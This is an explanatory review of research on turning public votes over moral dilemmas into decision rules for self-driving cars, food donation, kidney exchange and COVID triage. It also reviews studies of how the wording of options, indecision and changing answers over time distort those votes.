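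To test the model, they drew samples of between 4 and 128 people from 10,000 visitors who had completed a session, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers, and used it to predict the remaining five. They compared it with three simpler models. Two gave everyone the same weights, and the third gave each person separate weights without sharing information between people, much as Noothigattu and colleagues had done. Adding more people did not improve the third model's predictions, because each person's weights depended only on that person's eight answers. Their model, which shared information across people, improved as the sample grew and predicted better than all three.

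So later work did improve prediction, and Noothigattu and colleagues cite this result as a way to compensate for their shortage of comparisons. But a person with unusual views and only eight answers will look more typical than they are, which matters if the aim is to represent everyone. Someone also has to decide which group each voter belongs to. The model describes individuals and groups but does not combine their views into a collective decision. Kim and colleagues left that step to the method of Noothigattu and colleagues, so the questions about averaging remain.

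### Do the weights add up?

All of these models assume that an alternative's value is the sum of its parts. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) tested this assumption on 12.5 million Moral Machine decisions between two groups of pedestrians. It compared additive models with a neural network, which can learn almost any pattern in the answers if it has enough data. The additive models did better on small samples, but the network overtook them at around 100,000 decisions.

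Their figures, unlike the 98.2% above, measure how often a model predicted a real person's choice in data that wasn't used to fit it. The table gives the results from their longer study, *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, which used 15.2 million decisions. Every model in the table applies the same weights to all voters.

| Model | Votes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 63.0% |
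| A weight for each type of character | 71.9% |
| Character weights and both penalties | 75.6% |
| The same, with extra principles and combinations of features | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Predicting from people's actual answers to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row is roughly the best any model could do without knowing who is voting, because people disagree about the same dilemma. It is slightly too high because, unlike the other figures in the table, it was calculated on the same answers it predicts. Simple addition does well by this standard, and all the later refinements together gained 1.2 percentage points.

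An average like this can hide serious mistakes about particular cases. In one dilemma, the car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and it can save her by swerving into a cat that is crossing legally. About 78% of respondents saved the woman. The neural network predicted 80%, but the additive model of Agrawal and colleagues predicted only 41%, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the extra weight it gave to a woman over a cat. A car that followed the additive model would have killed her against the wishes of a large majority.

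Agrawal and colleagues corrected this by adding a principle that humans always come before animals. That created a new error, since respondents did not extend the principle to criminals. In a follow-up experiment, people chose to save a criminal over a dog 11% to 28% less often than they chose to save an old man, a homeless man or an ordinary man. Age and the law also interact. Respondents were more forgiving of a child crossing illegally alone than of a child doing so with an adult, whereas if weights simply added up, putting one more woman on each side of the road would change nothing.

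Noothigattu and colleagues add up their weights in the same way, so their model cannot represent exceptions like these. The extra terms make predictions more accurate, but not necessarily more acceptable. A model that accurately reproduces people's votes will also reproduce the lower value they put on a criminal's life, and a designer may have good reason to leave that term out.

### Extracting rules that people can read

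Few citizens could tell what policy a list of 23 averaged weights amounts to. In *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020) tried to turn votes into explicit rules instead. They want experts to choose the relevant features before the public votes.

Awad and colleagues selected 16 Moral Machine dilemmas that set two people against one, women against men, and people crossing legally against people crossing illegally. Half involved adults and half involved children. About 1,200 people had given roughly 15,500 answers to these dilemmas. For each dilemma, Awad and colleagues recorded how the alternative that the majority preferred differed from the other. For example, it might spare one fewer person but more people who were crossing legally.

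They then used inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical rules consistent with every example. The search starts with a rule so general that it covers every choice. The software tightens the conditions until the rule no longer covers any choice the majority rejected, and adds alternative conditions until it covers every choice the majority made. The finished rule has the form "prefer this action if these conditions hold, or if those do". In their invented example of the robot caregiver, the robot must call the doctor if accepting the patient's refusal would cause any harm, or if the patient would lose a substantial benefit.

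Awad and colleagues summarise the policy resulting from the Moral Machine data as "spare the legal over the illegal". The majority favoured the people crossing legally in all 16 dilemmas, even when that meant saving one person instead of two.

Rules like this can handle exceptions that a sum of weights cannot. They also make decisions easier to explain, because an investigator can see which condition led to an action and which dilemmas that condition came from. However, the rule that the software produced is longer than the summary, which people wrote after inspecting the results. It includes conditions about the numbers of women, men and young people spared, although legality alone would have separated all 16 verdicts. Anyone who installed the longer rule in a German car would have to explain those conditions to regulators who prohibit distinctions by age and sex.

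Taking the majority's choice first also discards information. A dilemma that splits voters 51 to 49 has the same effect on the rule as one that splits them 95 to 5, and the method ignores strength of preference. It would choose X for the three voters in the earlier example. The number of dilemmas needed grows very quickly with the number of features, so the method suits a narrow policy question better than the full range of crashes. Awad and colleagues did not test whether their rule predicts votes on new dilemmas.

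### Voting over ethical principles

The last approach treats people's principles, rather than the people themselves, as the voters. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that someone unsure which moral theory is right can treat the theories as voters and combine their rankings with a Borda count. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* (Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to a whole population, using the answers of 51,122 Moral Machine visitors who completed all 13 dilemmas.

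They wrote down six principles that a car could follow:

- Save as many lives as possible, counting animals.
- Save as many human lives as possible.
- Save as many years of human life as possible. With the ages they assumed, a child has 75 years left, an adult 50 and an elderly person 25.
- Sacrifice the passengers before hitting pedestrians.
- Sacrifice the passengers before hitting pedestrians, and if that is impossible, do not swerve.
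- Save pedestrians who are crossing legally.

For each visitor, Kuilman and colleagues calculated the share of choices that clearly followed each principle. They averaged these shares across visitors and used the averages to divide 100 seats in an imaginary parliament among the six principles. In each new dilemma, every delegate gives each alternative 1, 0 or −1 points, with 0 if the delegate's principle has no clear implication. They compared this version of the Borda count with an ordinary majority vote and with a system in which the largest bloc always decides.

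This approach usefully filters the public's preferences. None of the six principles mentions sex, fitness or social status, so a general preference for executives over homeless people cannot influence the car's decisions. Anyone can also see which principles a decision respects and which it violates.

The result depends heavily on who writes the list of principles. A visitor who saves five adults instead of two follows the first three principles, so a single concern for saving more people can fill three blocs of seats. Virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do, got no seats because the researchers could not turn it into a formula. With only two alternatives, the Borda count differs from a majority vote mainly by letting delegates abstain.

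Kuilman and colleagues measured success by how many principles each decision respected or violated, rather than by whether it matched what people had chosen, so the study does not show whether prediction improved. The Borda count seemed to do well on average, but the results varied widely between dilemmas, with a standard deviation of about one principle out of six. The researchers declined to say whether its advantage was statistically significant because they thought the claim would mislead readers even if it were true. Wording the principles differently could change the result, and a good average does not make up for an unacceptable decision in a rare case. They also worry that a car could learn the wrong meaning of a principle, for instance by treating anyone halfway across the road as crossing legally. In their view, researchers should find better grounds for the principles and a way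 to check that a machine has followed them before comparing voting rules.

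## How has the method worked in food donation, kidney exchange and patient triage?

Researchers have tried scenario voting on decisions about surplus food, donor kidneys and hospital care during the COVID-19 pandemic. These decisions are easier to study than those in fatal crashes, which nobody can stage to test whether a rule built from votes works well. There is also usually time for a person to check a decision before anyone acts on it.

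### Food donation

412 Food Rescue is a charity in Pittsburgh that redistributes surplus food. When a shop has food close to its expiry date, a dispatcher picks an organisation to receive it, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day, each dispatcher handles more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whichever recipient was convenient or came to mind, and 20% of the recipient organisations ended up with 70% of the donations. The charity wanted software that would spread the food more fairly. But donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so sending more food to poor areas could mean longer drives, and the staff were unsure how to weigh fairness against distance.

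Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year helping the people involved settle this balance themselves (*WeBuildAI*, 2019). The 23 participants, all but one of them white, were three staff, eight employees of recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. The people who eat the food did not take part. The researchers reasoned that these clients knew little about how the deliveries worked, and the charity had no contact details for them, so employees of the pantries and shelters spoke on their behalf.

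The features came from an earlier study of what people connected with the charity considered a fair allocation. Three describe the neighbourhood an organisation serves: its poverty rate, typical income and access to fresh food. The others are driving time, number of clients, weeks since the last donation, number of donations in the past three months, and whether the food is a common type. The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation, in case participants used them to guess clients' race, sex or age.

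Participants could build two models of their own priorities. For the first, they compared 40 to 50 random pairs of recipients while thinking aloud, and software fitted weights to their choices using the same kind of model that Noothigattu and colleagues had used for cars. For the second, they wrote a scoring rule by hand that set how many points a recipient should get for each feature. Thirteen participants then made another 50 to 100 comparisons to update the fitted model.

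A researcher later showed each participant both models, the fitted one and the handwritten one, without saying which was which, and went through the cases where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Of the 15 people who reached this stage, ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rule. On 50 new comparisons, the fitted models predicted 83% of a person's answers on average, and the handwritten rules predicted 78%. One man chose his rule even though it predicted 76% of his answers and the fitted model predicted 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles, and he did not trust his own case-by-case answers.

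The two methods could also bring out different priorities in the same person. One staff member favoured poor neighbourhoods when she wrote her rule, but gave more weight to driving time when she compared pairs, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work. She eventually chose the model fitted to her comparisons. It is hard to say which model was closer to her real view. Using only one method would have hidden the difference.

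When a donation comes in, each participant's model ranks all the eligible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. This takes about five seconds, which is far too slow for a self-driving car but fine for a dispatcher, so Lee and colleagues didn't need to average everyone's weights into a single model. As a result, a participant with extreme weights has no more influence than anyone else in the same group.

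The groups did not have equal influence. All but one participant thought a group's share of the vote should depend on its role, and the average of their proposals gave 46% to staff, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Nearly everyone put staff first, because they know the whole operation, and nearly everyone, including the donors, put donors last. The gap between individual voters was wider because the groups differed in size. Each of the three staff members had about 15 of the 100 votes, while each recipient organisation had three.

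Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared its choices with those the dispatchers had made. The Gini index in the table measures inequality, from 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations to 100 if one organisation receives them all.

| | Dispatchers | Voted algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations | 68 | 42 |
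| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The food reached more organisations and somewhat poorer areas, and the drives became slightly shorter. A random draw among eligible recipients would have spread the donations even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, so evenness alone is weak evidence of the quality of the votes. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence, because a random draw would not favour them.

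However, Lee and colleagues compared the voting-based algorithm with busy dispatchers working partly from memory. They did not test an algorithm that they or the charity's managers had designed without a vote, so some of the improvement, perhaps most of it, may come from software searching the whole list of recipients. The test also left out the dispatcher, who in the actual design sees the top twelve recipients, with an explanation of each, and makes the final choice.

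In interviews, the participants said the process had made both the algorithm and the charity seem fairer and more trustworthy. One volunteer who had doubted that an algorithm could help came to trust it "wholeheartedly". Another saw that the staff's models gave little weight to poverty, income and food access, concluded that the charity had different principles from hers, and trusted the charity less. She still considered the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to build it, though she wondered how much effort the others had put into their models.

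These participants had volunteered for the study, and most had spent hours with the researchers. One donor said he thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust the people building it. Staff at a pantry that joins the charity later won't have that experience, and the study doesn't show whether hearing about the process would be enough to earn their trust.

The staff also learned things that would have been useful without any algorithm. They had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but some volunteers' models gave recipients' needs just as much weight. They also found that they disagreed with each other about whether to favour large or medium-sized organisations. Lee and colleagues built their tool into the software the charity already used to manage its contacts, but its use on live donations was still only planned when they published.

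### Kidney exchange

The 289 online workers in the kidney study had a much simpler task, with eight types of patient and no chance to revise their answers. They largely agreed about the extremes. They chose the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank in 94% of the comparisons that included that type, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission in 6.4%. They also penalised heavy drinking more than cancer.

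Freedman and colleagues calculated each type's score with the Bradley–Terry model, which treats every comparison as a contest between two players. If patient i has the score p(i) and patient j has the score p(j), the probability that a random respondent chooses i is:

P(i over j) = p(i) / (p(i) + p(j))

Suppose 90 out of 100 people would give a kidney to a young patient rather than an old one. The young patient's score must be nine times the old patient's, because 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. Suppose also that all 100 people expect the transplant to give the young patient 11 more years of life and the old patient 10, and that the 10 people who choose the old patient do so for some other reason. The scores are still nine to one, although everyone agrees that the young patient's benefit is only 1.1 times as large. If the young patient stood to gain 40 years, the same 90 people might make the same choice,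 in which case the scores would not change.

This gap between scores and benefits would matter a great deal if the software chose the plan with the highest total score. In the real data, the most popular type of patient scored 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236. Four patients of the second type would total 0.944, so the software would choose a plan that treats one patient with no history of cancer over a plan that treats four with skin cancer in remission. Using the scores only to break ties avoids this problem.

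Freedman and colleagues also checked whether the size of the scores affects which plan wins a tie. They kept the patients in the same order but replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers, from 1 down to 0.993, and the simulated results hardly changed. So the ranking is mostly what matters for breaking ties, and the doubtful step of converting percentages into benefits does little harm there.

Using the votes to break ties had a large effect on which patients were matched. Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching 20 times, with patients and their donors joining and leaving the pool and half of the planned transplants falling through. The software found a match for about 62% of the pairs with or without the votes. Every type of patient had roughly that chance when the votes weren't used, but when they were, the most popular type was matched nearly twice as often as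 the least popular.

Almost all of this difference was among pairs whose blood types make them hard to match. A patient with type O blood can accept a kidney only from a type O donor, and a donor with type AB can give only to a type AB patient. Other pairs usually find a match however the software breaks ties. So the rule, although it only broke ties, had a considerable effect on the patients who already had the worst chances of a match.

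Most real kidney exchanges already give some possible transplants more weight than others, according to Freedman and colleagues, and a committee often sets these weights in an ad hoc and opaque way. The US system, for instance, considers whether a patient has previously donated an organ. A public vote would therefore be another way to set weights that most exchanges already use. The researchers conclude that there is no fundamental technical obstacle to using votes this way.

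### Patient triage

Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm*, asked 193 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers how hospitals should prioritise COVID-19 patients when there isn't enough care for everyone. Of these workers, 49% said they worked in healthcare. They compared whole policies, not individual patients. Because a policy affects many patients, they could weigh saving more people in total against, for example, a smaller gap between two groups. The kidney voters had no way to express such a view.

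Policies can differ in many ways, but people get tired of answering questions. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, who developed the method that the triage study tested, say in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) that surveys of this type usually stop at around ten questions. With so few, it matters which ones people see.

Their algorithm chooses each question based on the previous answers. In an invented example, policies have just two features, the number of patients who survive and how equal survival is between neighbourhoods. A voter gives survival a weight w, between 0 and 1, and equality the remaining 1 − w. The algorithm first asks the voter to choose between policy A, which is one point better on survival, and policy B, which is one point better on equality. A voter who picks A must have a w of at least 0.5, which eliminates half the range.

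In the next question, the algorithm could make A one point better on survival and B three points better on equality. The voter would now choose A only if w were at least 0.75, so a voter who switches to B has a w between 0.5 and 0.75. A randomly chosen question could easily have added no information. For example, if A had been two points better on survival and B one point better on equality, anyone with a w above one third would have picked A, and the voter's first answer had already shown that w was higher than that.

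With more features, there is a weight for each, and the combinations of weights that are still possible form a many-sided shape in a space with many dimensions. Each answer rules out part of this shape. Other adaptive methods are designed to make it as small as possible, whereas Vayanos and colleagues aim for a good recommendation. If one of the available policies is best for everyone with a w between 0.5 and 0.75, finding out exactly where in that range a voter lies would not change the recommendation.

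For each question it could ask, the algorithm works out which policy it would recommend after each possible answer and how bad that policy could be for a voter whose weights have not been ruled out. It then selects the question with the least bad worst case. One measure of "bad" is regret, the gap between the recommended policy and the best one available for that voter. The algorithm also allows for a limited amount of error in the answers, since people sometimes contradict themselves. According to the USC Center for AI in Society's *Preference Elicitation for Decision Making Assistance in Social Work-Related Interventions*, respondents can also answer that they are indifferent between the two policies. Finding the ideal sequence of questions would take too much computing, so the algorithm uses an approximation and plans again after every answer.

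Each worker in the triage study answered ten adaptive questions and ten random ones, then judged the two policies that the software recommended, one from each set. Of the 155 people who clearly preferred one, about 94 chose the policy from the adaptive questions and about 61 chose the policy from the random ones. Johnston and colleagues describe this as a 21% advantage, which is the difference between the two policies' shares of those 155 people. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about one time in a hundred, so the advantage is probably real. It is also modest, because almost four in ten preferred the policy from the random questions and another 38 people had no clear preference.

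Adaptive questions can also backfire. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested two other adaptive methods on simulated voters. When there were many features and voters changed their priorities drastically partway through, adaptive questions did no better than random ones, and sometimes worse, because the software had based later questions on outdated answers. The advantage also vanished when voters decided very differently from how the software assumed, for instance by applying a short series of yes-or-no tests instead of adding up weighted features. Small inconsistencies did much less damage. Research in moral psychology suggests that people's answers to moral dilemmas do shift and waver, so the warning applies to real voters too.

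The triage study produced a separate recommendation for each worker and had no rule for combining them. This makes sense because Vayanos and colleagues designed the method to help officials at the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority choose a policy for allocating scarce housing, and a small group of officials may be able to compare and discuss their recommendations. To use the method for a public vote, someone would have to combine people's weights, because adaptive surveys ask everyone different questions and there are no common ballots to count.

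### Who voted, and what their votes decided

| | Food donation | Kidney exchange | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What voters knew | The service at first hand, plus several sessions with researchers | A short description of waiting lists | About half reported working in healthcare |
| How the result affected them | Directly, though the food's eventual users had no vote | No particular stake | No more than other potential patients |
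| What their votes decided | A shortlist for a dispatcher | Ties between plans, in simulation | A recommendation to each voter |

The food voters were the best informed of the three groups, largely because they were the most affected. They knew what a long drive or a missed delivery meant. But being affected also gave them interests of their own. A large pantry, for example, benefits from a rule that favours large organisations. Lee and colleagues think that nobody could gain from misreporting their priorities, since each person's model is used to vote on many unpredictable donations. That seems right for elaborate schemes, but a pantry could benefit from stating a general preference for organisations its own size without predicting any donations. The kidney voters had no such interests, but they also had no strong reason to think hard about their answers.

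The voters who knew the most did not have the most power. A human dispatcher could overrule the best-informed voters, and almost all participants were glad of that, since a dispatcher may know things that the data leaves out. The kidney voters knew far less, yet their scores would take effect automatically. Using the scores only to break ties is a sensible precaution when voters know little, but it may not be enough, since the scores still nearly doubled some patients' chances.

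### Use since then

None of the three studies let votes decide real cases. Lee and colleagues used past donations, Freedman and colleagues used simulated patients, and Johnston and colleagues gave their recommendations to survey respondents instead of hospitals. No hospital or housing agency appears to have adopted the triage method since. UT Austin's *Current Projects* describes a partnership with an international food rescue organisation that uses the same participatory approach as WeBuildAI, which at least suggests that charities are still interested.

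In 2025, researchers turned to interviews. Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues (2025), in *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, asked 13 policymakers in Los Angeles whether they were open to using AI to match homeless people with housing. Researchers had already proposed several such algorithms, but it was unclear whether practitioners were adopting them and what happened when they did. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews with 20 people about how they would choose which patient should receive a kidney. It examines whether a model fitted to pairwise comparisons can capture how people form a moral judgment, even in a simple task, which is a question that comes before any deployment.

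## Do the votes measure what people care about?

Votes can misrepresent the voters even when the sample is good and the software combines the votes correctly. A person who picks one of two patients may be nearly indifferent between them, may pick the other one next week, or may think that nobody should compare patients in that way. In most research on these problems, researchers repeat the exercise or change one detail of it, and check whether the answers change.

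### An option to treat people equally

The Moral Machine gave visitors no way to say that cars should ignore age. Bigman and Gray included such an option in their study. They analysed answers from 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to eight questions about how to program self-driving cars. The samples roughly resembled the two countries' populations. About half of the participants had two options per question, such as killing elderly people to save children or killing children to save elderly people. The others had a third option, to treat the lives of both groups equally.

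The answers to the two-option questions closely matched the Moral Machine's worldwide results. For example, 87.7% of people chose to save women rather than men. When a third option let people treat both groups equally, 97.9% chose it for men and women, and about 80% chose it for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

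Bigman and Gray conclude that the apparent wish to treat people unequally comes from the format. They imagine a Moral Machine that made visitors choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but would not show that anyone wants racist cars on the road. In a further study, they asked 993 Americans which of two cars to allow on the road. One car would consider only the structure of the situation, such as how many people were at risk, and the other would also consider personal features such as age, sex and status. The car that considered only structure received 89.9% of the votes.

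In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, published alongside, the Moral Machine team (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues) objects to the wording of the third option. The other two options mention killing and the third does not, although one could equally describe it as a car that will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had partly tested this in a study of 843 Americans, where the third option was a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

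The wording matters a good deal but can't explain the whole result. With the harsher wording, 92.6% of people still wanted cars to ignore sex, 88.8% to ignore fitness and 84.7% to ignore status. Lawfulness was the main exception, since 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. Even the largest fall would have left slightly more than half of respondents wanting cars to ignore age.

Awad and colleagues also argue that visitors could express a belief in equal treatment by deciding every case on other grounds. If millions of them had ignored age, its measured effect would have been close to zero. This is true, but it would be hard for someone clicking through pictures to notice the problem and then consistently answer in a way that avoids it.

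Awad and colleagues' best evidence comes from a previously unreported part of the website. After the thirteen crashes, visitors could set a slider for each of the nine trade-offs, with the midpoint giving both sides equal importance. Among the 585,531 people who used this page, the preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for people crossing legally remained strong. For sex, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and swerving, the most common position was the middle. The two methods gave clearly different results only for social status. When choosing between crashes, people had favoured executives over homeless people, but on the slider they most often gave both groups equal importance. Awad and colleagues accept that the crash choices may reflect a bias that the same people would be unhappy to see a car act on.

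However, each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's own choices, so anyone who left it alone repeated the forced-choice result. The pattern also held among people who had moved the relevant slider, but the starting point may have influenced where they stopped, and they had all just spent a session choosing between groups.

The two sides agree more than their exchange suggests, since by both methods most people want cars to ignore sex, fitness and status. Their serious disagreement is about age, where the two methods may measure different things. A person can want cars to ignore age and still save the child if forced to choose. Awad and colleagues themselves say these preferences may be fragmented and not yet settled. Bigman and Gray's question is more relevant to a designer deciding whether a car should use age at all. But "treat them equally" doesn't determine who dies in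 a particular crash, so the designer would still need a rule based on the number of people at risk, staying in lane or chance.

### Letting voters toss a coin

The kidney studies have the same problem with single cases, since voters who don't want to choose between two patients usually have to. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) put 15 choices between kidney patients, who differed in age, drinking and number of young dependents, to two groups. One group had to pick a patient, while the other could also choose to let a coin flip decide. The table adds up all the answers, with "majority patient" meaning whichever patient received more votes in a given choice.

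| | Majority patient | Other patient | Flip a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose (60 people) | 751 | 149 | not offered |
| Coin offered (62 people) | 581 | 74 | 275 |

When people could choose a coin flip, they did so for 30% of their answers. The majority patients got 89% of the remaining votes, compared with 83% from the people who had to choose a patient. If the two groups were otherwise alike, those who used the coin would have picked the majority patient about 70% of the time if forced to choose. They therefore leaned towards that patient, though less strongly than other voters, and preferred not to act on it. Researchers who model preferences often assume that such people see no real difference between the alternatives. Under that assumption, each coin flip counts as half a vote for each patient, which gives the majority patients 77% of the vote, less than they got when people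 had to choose.

Requiring everyone to choose can change the winner of a close vote. In an invented example from McElfresh and colleagues, X beats Y by 10 votes to 6 when everyone must choose. If the same people may abstain, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5 and 7 people are undecided. Splitting those 7 votes equally makes Y the winner by 8.5 to 7.5. Which result is right depends on why the seven people did not want to choose.

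McElfresh and colleagues turn several possible reasons into formulas. Each of the three responses (patient A, patient B or the coin) gets a score, and the probability of a response is:

P(response) = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all three responses)

Suppose a voter thinks that A's youth is worth 3 points and B's dependents are worth 1 point, so A is 2 points better overall, and that the coin has a score of 0.5. If people are undecided only when the alternatives are close, A scores 2 and B scores −2, and the voter flips the coin 18% of the time. But people may also be undecided when each patient has some advantage over the other. The formula for this uses each patient's worst comparison as their score, so A scores −1 for dependents and B scores −3 for youth. The same voter then flips the coin 80% of the time.

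Counting half a vote for each outcome is reasonable for a voter of the first kind, who can accept either one when the patients are similar. For a voter of the second kind, who sees a serious objection to both outcomes, it hides that objection. McElfresh and colleagues also cite research in moral psychology on people who do not want to "play god". These people may favour a lottery however different the patients are, which comes close to the equal treatment that Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted.

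The wording of an option that favors neither patient could also affect the votes. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which tested language models instead of voters, used "Flip a coin" in one experiment and statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" in another. A human voter could easily agree that both patients deserve the kidney and still be appalled by the idea of flipping a coin.

### The same question on another day

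If people are torn between two patients, they may choose differently on different days. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to make 60 choices between kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared in every session, but the researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to make the repeated choices harder to recognise. They ran two studies and analysed the people who had answered at least half of the questions, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

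People hardly ever changed their answers when nearly everyone agreed on a choice, but they were less consistent on choices that divided the group. In the three contested choices in the second study, between 12% and 14% of answers differed from the person's usual one. Across both studies, Boerstler and colleagues reported a range of around 10% to 18% for controversial choices. These percentages indicate more inconsistency than they seem to, because the measure cannot exceed 50%. Even someone who answered at random 20 times would differ from their usual answer only about 41% of the time. Consistency varied widely between individuals, and only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six choices.

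Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. The researchers discarded sessions in which people failed an attention check, and a confirmation window in the second study let people correct a mistaken click, which they did less than 2% of the time. In the contested choices, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. In one of these choices, they averaged 13.7 seconds when they departed from it and 9.1 seconds when they didn't. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain it either, since people answered one choice with five differences the same way 99% of the time.

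The best predictor of consistency was how close the choice was. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each person's answers and used them to score each patient. The wider the gap between the two patients' scores, the more consistently the person chose, with a rank correlation of 0.54 in the contested choices. This is awkward for scenario voting, because designers hardly need votes on cases where everyone agrees, and answers to close choices are the most useful for learning how a person trades one feature against another.

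The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session. In the second study, models from two sessions with the same person matched on 80% of all possible choices, while models of two different people matched on 73%. Models of an imaginary voter who followed a fixed rule would have matched on 89%, so the fitting process accounts for some of the disagreement. The gap between 80% and 73% probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and were therefore less noisy.

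Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to the repeated choices 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when they found the choice difficult. People who took more features into account were also less consistent. Both studies shuffled the order of the features, which could explain some of these changes. McElfresh and colleagues call it well known that the order of questions and the set of options affect the preferences people express.

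Individuals' inconsistency matters less for a public vote than for a model of one person, because random changes in their answers mostly cancel out in a large electorate. A change that many people share does not cancel out, and Keswani and colleagues found one among the roughly 200 people who gave the steadiest answers. Over the sessions, these people came to rely on fewer features and gave more weight to the feature they considered most important.

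Some voters may have been working out what they really thought, in which case their later answers are the better guide, or they may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, in which case the earlier ones are. Keswani and colleagues admit that they can't tell which from the votes alone, even after several sessions, and want future studies to ask people for their reasons. For about 150 others, both the answers and the fitted weights kept shifting, and one kind of model made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for them than for the steadiest group. Software that fits each person's choices may therefore represent some voters much worse than others.

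### How people explain their choices

The interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* used two of the comparisons on which Boerstler and colleagues' respondents had wavered. Twenty Americans chose between the patients and explained their reasoning aloud. They split 14 to 6 on one comparison and 12 to 8 on the other.

Many participants did something that a sum of weighted features cannot represent. Half used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature unevenly. One participant cared whether a patient had dependents but not whether there were one or two, because a child losing a parent was terrible either way. Some counted time on the waiting list only after about five years, having learned that patients survive on dialysis for five to ten years on average. Others ignored small differences, or compared years of life gained first and considered dependents only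 if those years were close.

An additive model misrepresents a participant who cares only whether a patient has any dependents. Suppose this person gives 1 point for having any dependents and nothing extra for a second. If the model gives every dependent the same weight, and equal numbers of patients have none, one and two, the best fit is half a point per dependent. The model then underrates the difference between no dependents and one, and includes a difference between one and two that the participant doesn't see.

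Some participants also weighed a feature differently depending on the other features. Two thought dependents mattered only if they were young. Another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar. An additive model gives waiting time the same weight in every comparison.

However, many interviewees who were shown five strategies said that adding up weights was the closest to their own, although they could say only which features counted for more, not by how much. Additive models also predicted Moral Machine votes almost as well as a neural network did. If the aim is to predict most votes correctly, an additive model may be good enough.

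The interviews showed that people often gave the same weight to a feature for different reasons. Some counted heavy drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for the illness. The two groups would vote alike on most pairs, but they could disagree about a patient who gave up drinking ten years ago. A model fitted to their votes on drinks per day can't distinguish the two groups, even if it predicts those votes accurately.

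During the conversation, four participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant. One had said that a patient's expected working hours should not count, then saw the hours listed in a comparison and began to treat them as a sign of quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". Six expressed uncertainty about their judgments. Twenty people are too few to show how common any of this is, and people's explanations can be poor evidence of how they decided. But the thresholds and exceptions came up in a task with only six features, and most public decisions involve more.

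The format also gives voters no way to say that software should not make the choice at all. In the interviews, 17 of the 20 participants wanted AI to be used cautiously, with significant human oversight.

### Approving of a car and buying one

People's sincere moral judgments may also differ from what they want for themselves. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans about cars that sacrifice their passengers to save pedestrians. In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and only 23% supported the sacrifice when it would save just one.

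The results changed when the researchers asked about buying. In the third survey, people imagined riding with another person, such as a family member. They still rated the sacrifice as moral, though less so than when they imagined being alone. They then rated, on a scale up to 100, how likely they were to buy a car that always protected its passengers (median 50) and one that minimised deaths (median 19). In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points among several types of car. The one that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but 33 as a car to buy.

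A law could solve the problem by requiring every self-driving car to minimise deaths, but respondents' average support for one stayed below the middle of the scale in every scenario. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the law could therefore cause more deaths than it prevented if it kept people in conventional cars, which crash more often.

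These results don't show that the moral answers were false, since someone can think a tax is fair and still prefer not to pay it. They do mean that a vote on what a car should do is weak evidence of what people would buy, although predicting purchases was one of the uses the Moral Machine team suggested for its data. The purchase answers are also somewhat doubtful, because nobody in 2015 could buy either car. Bonnefon and colleagues say that these attitudes were formed early in a public debate and may not last.

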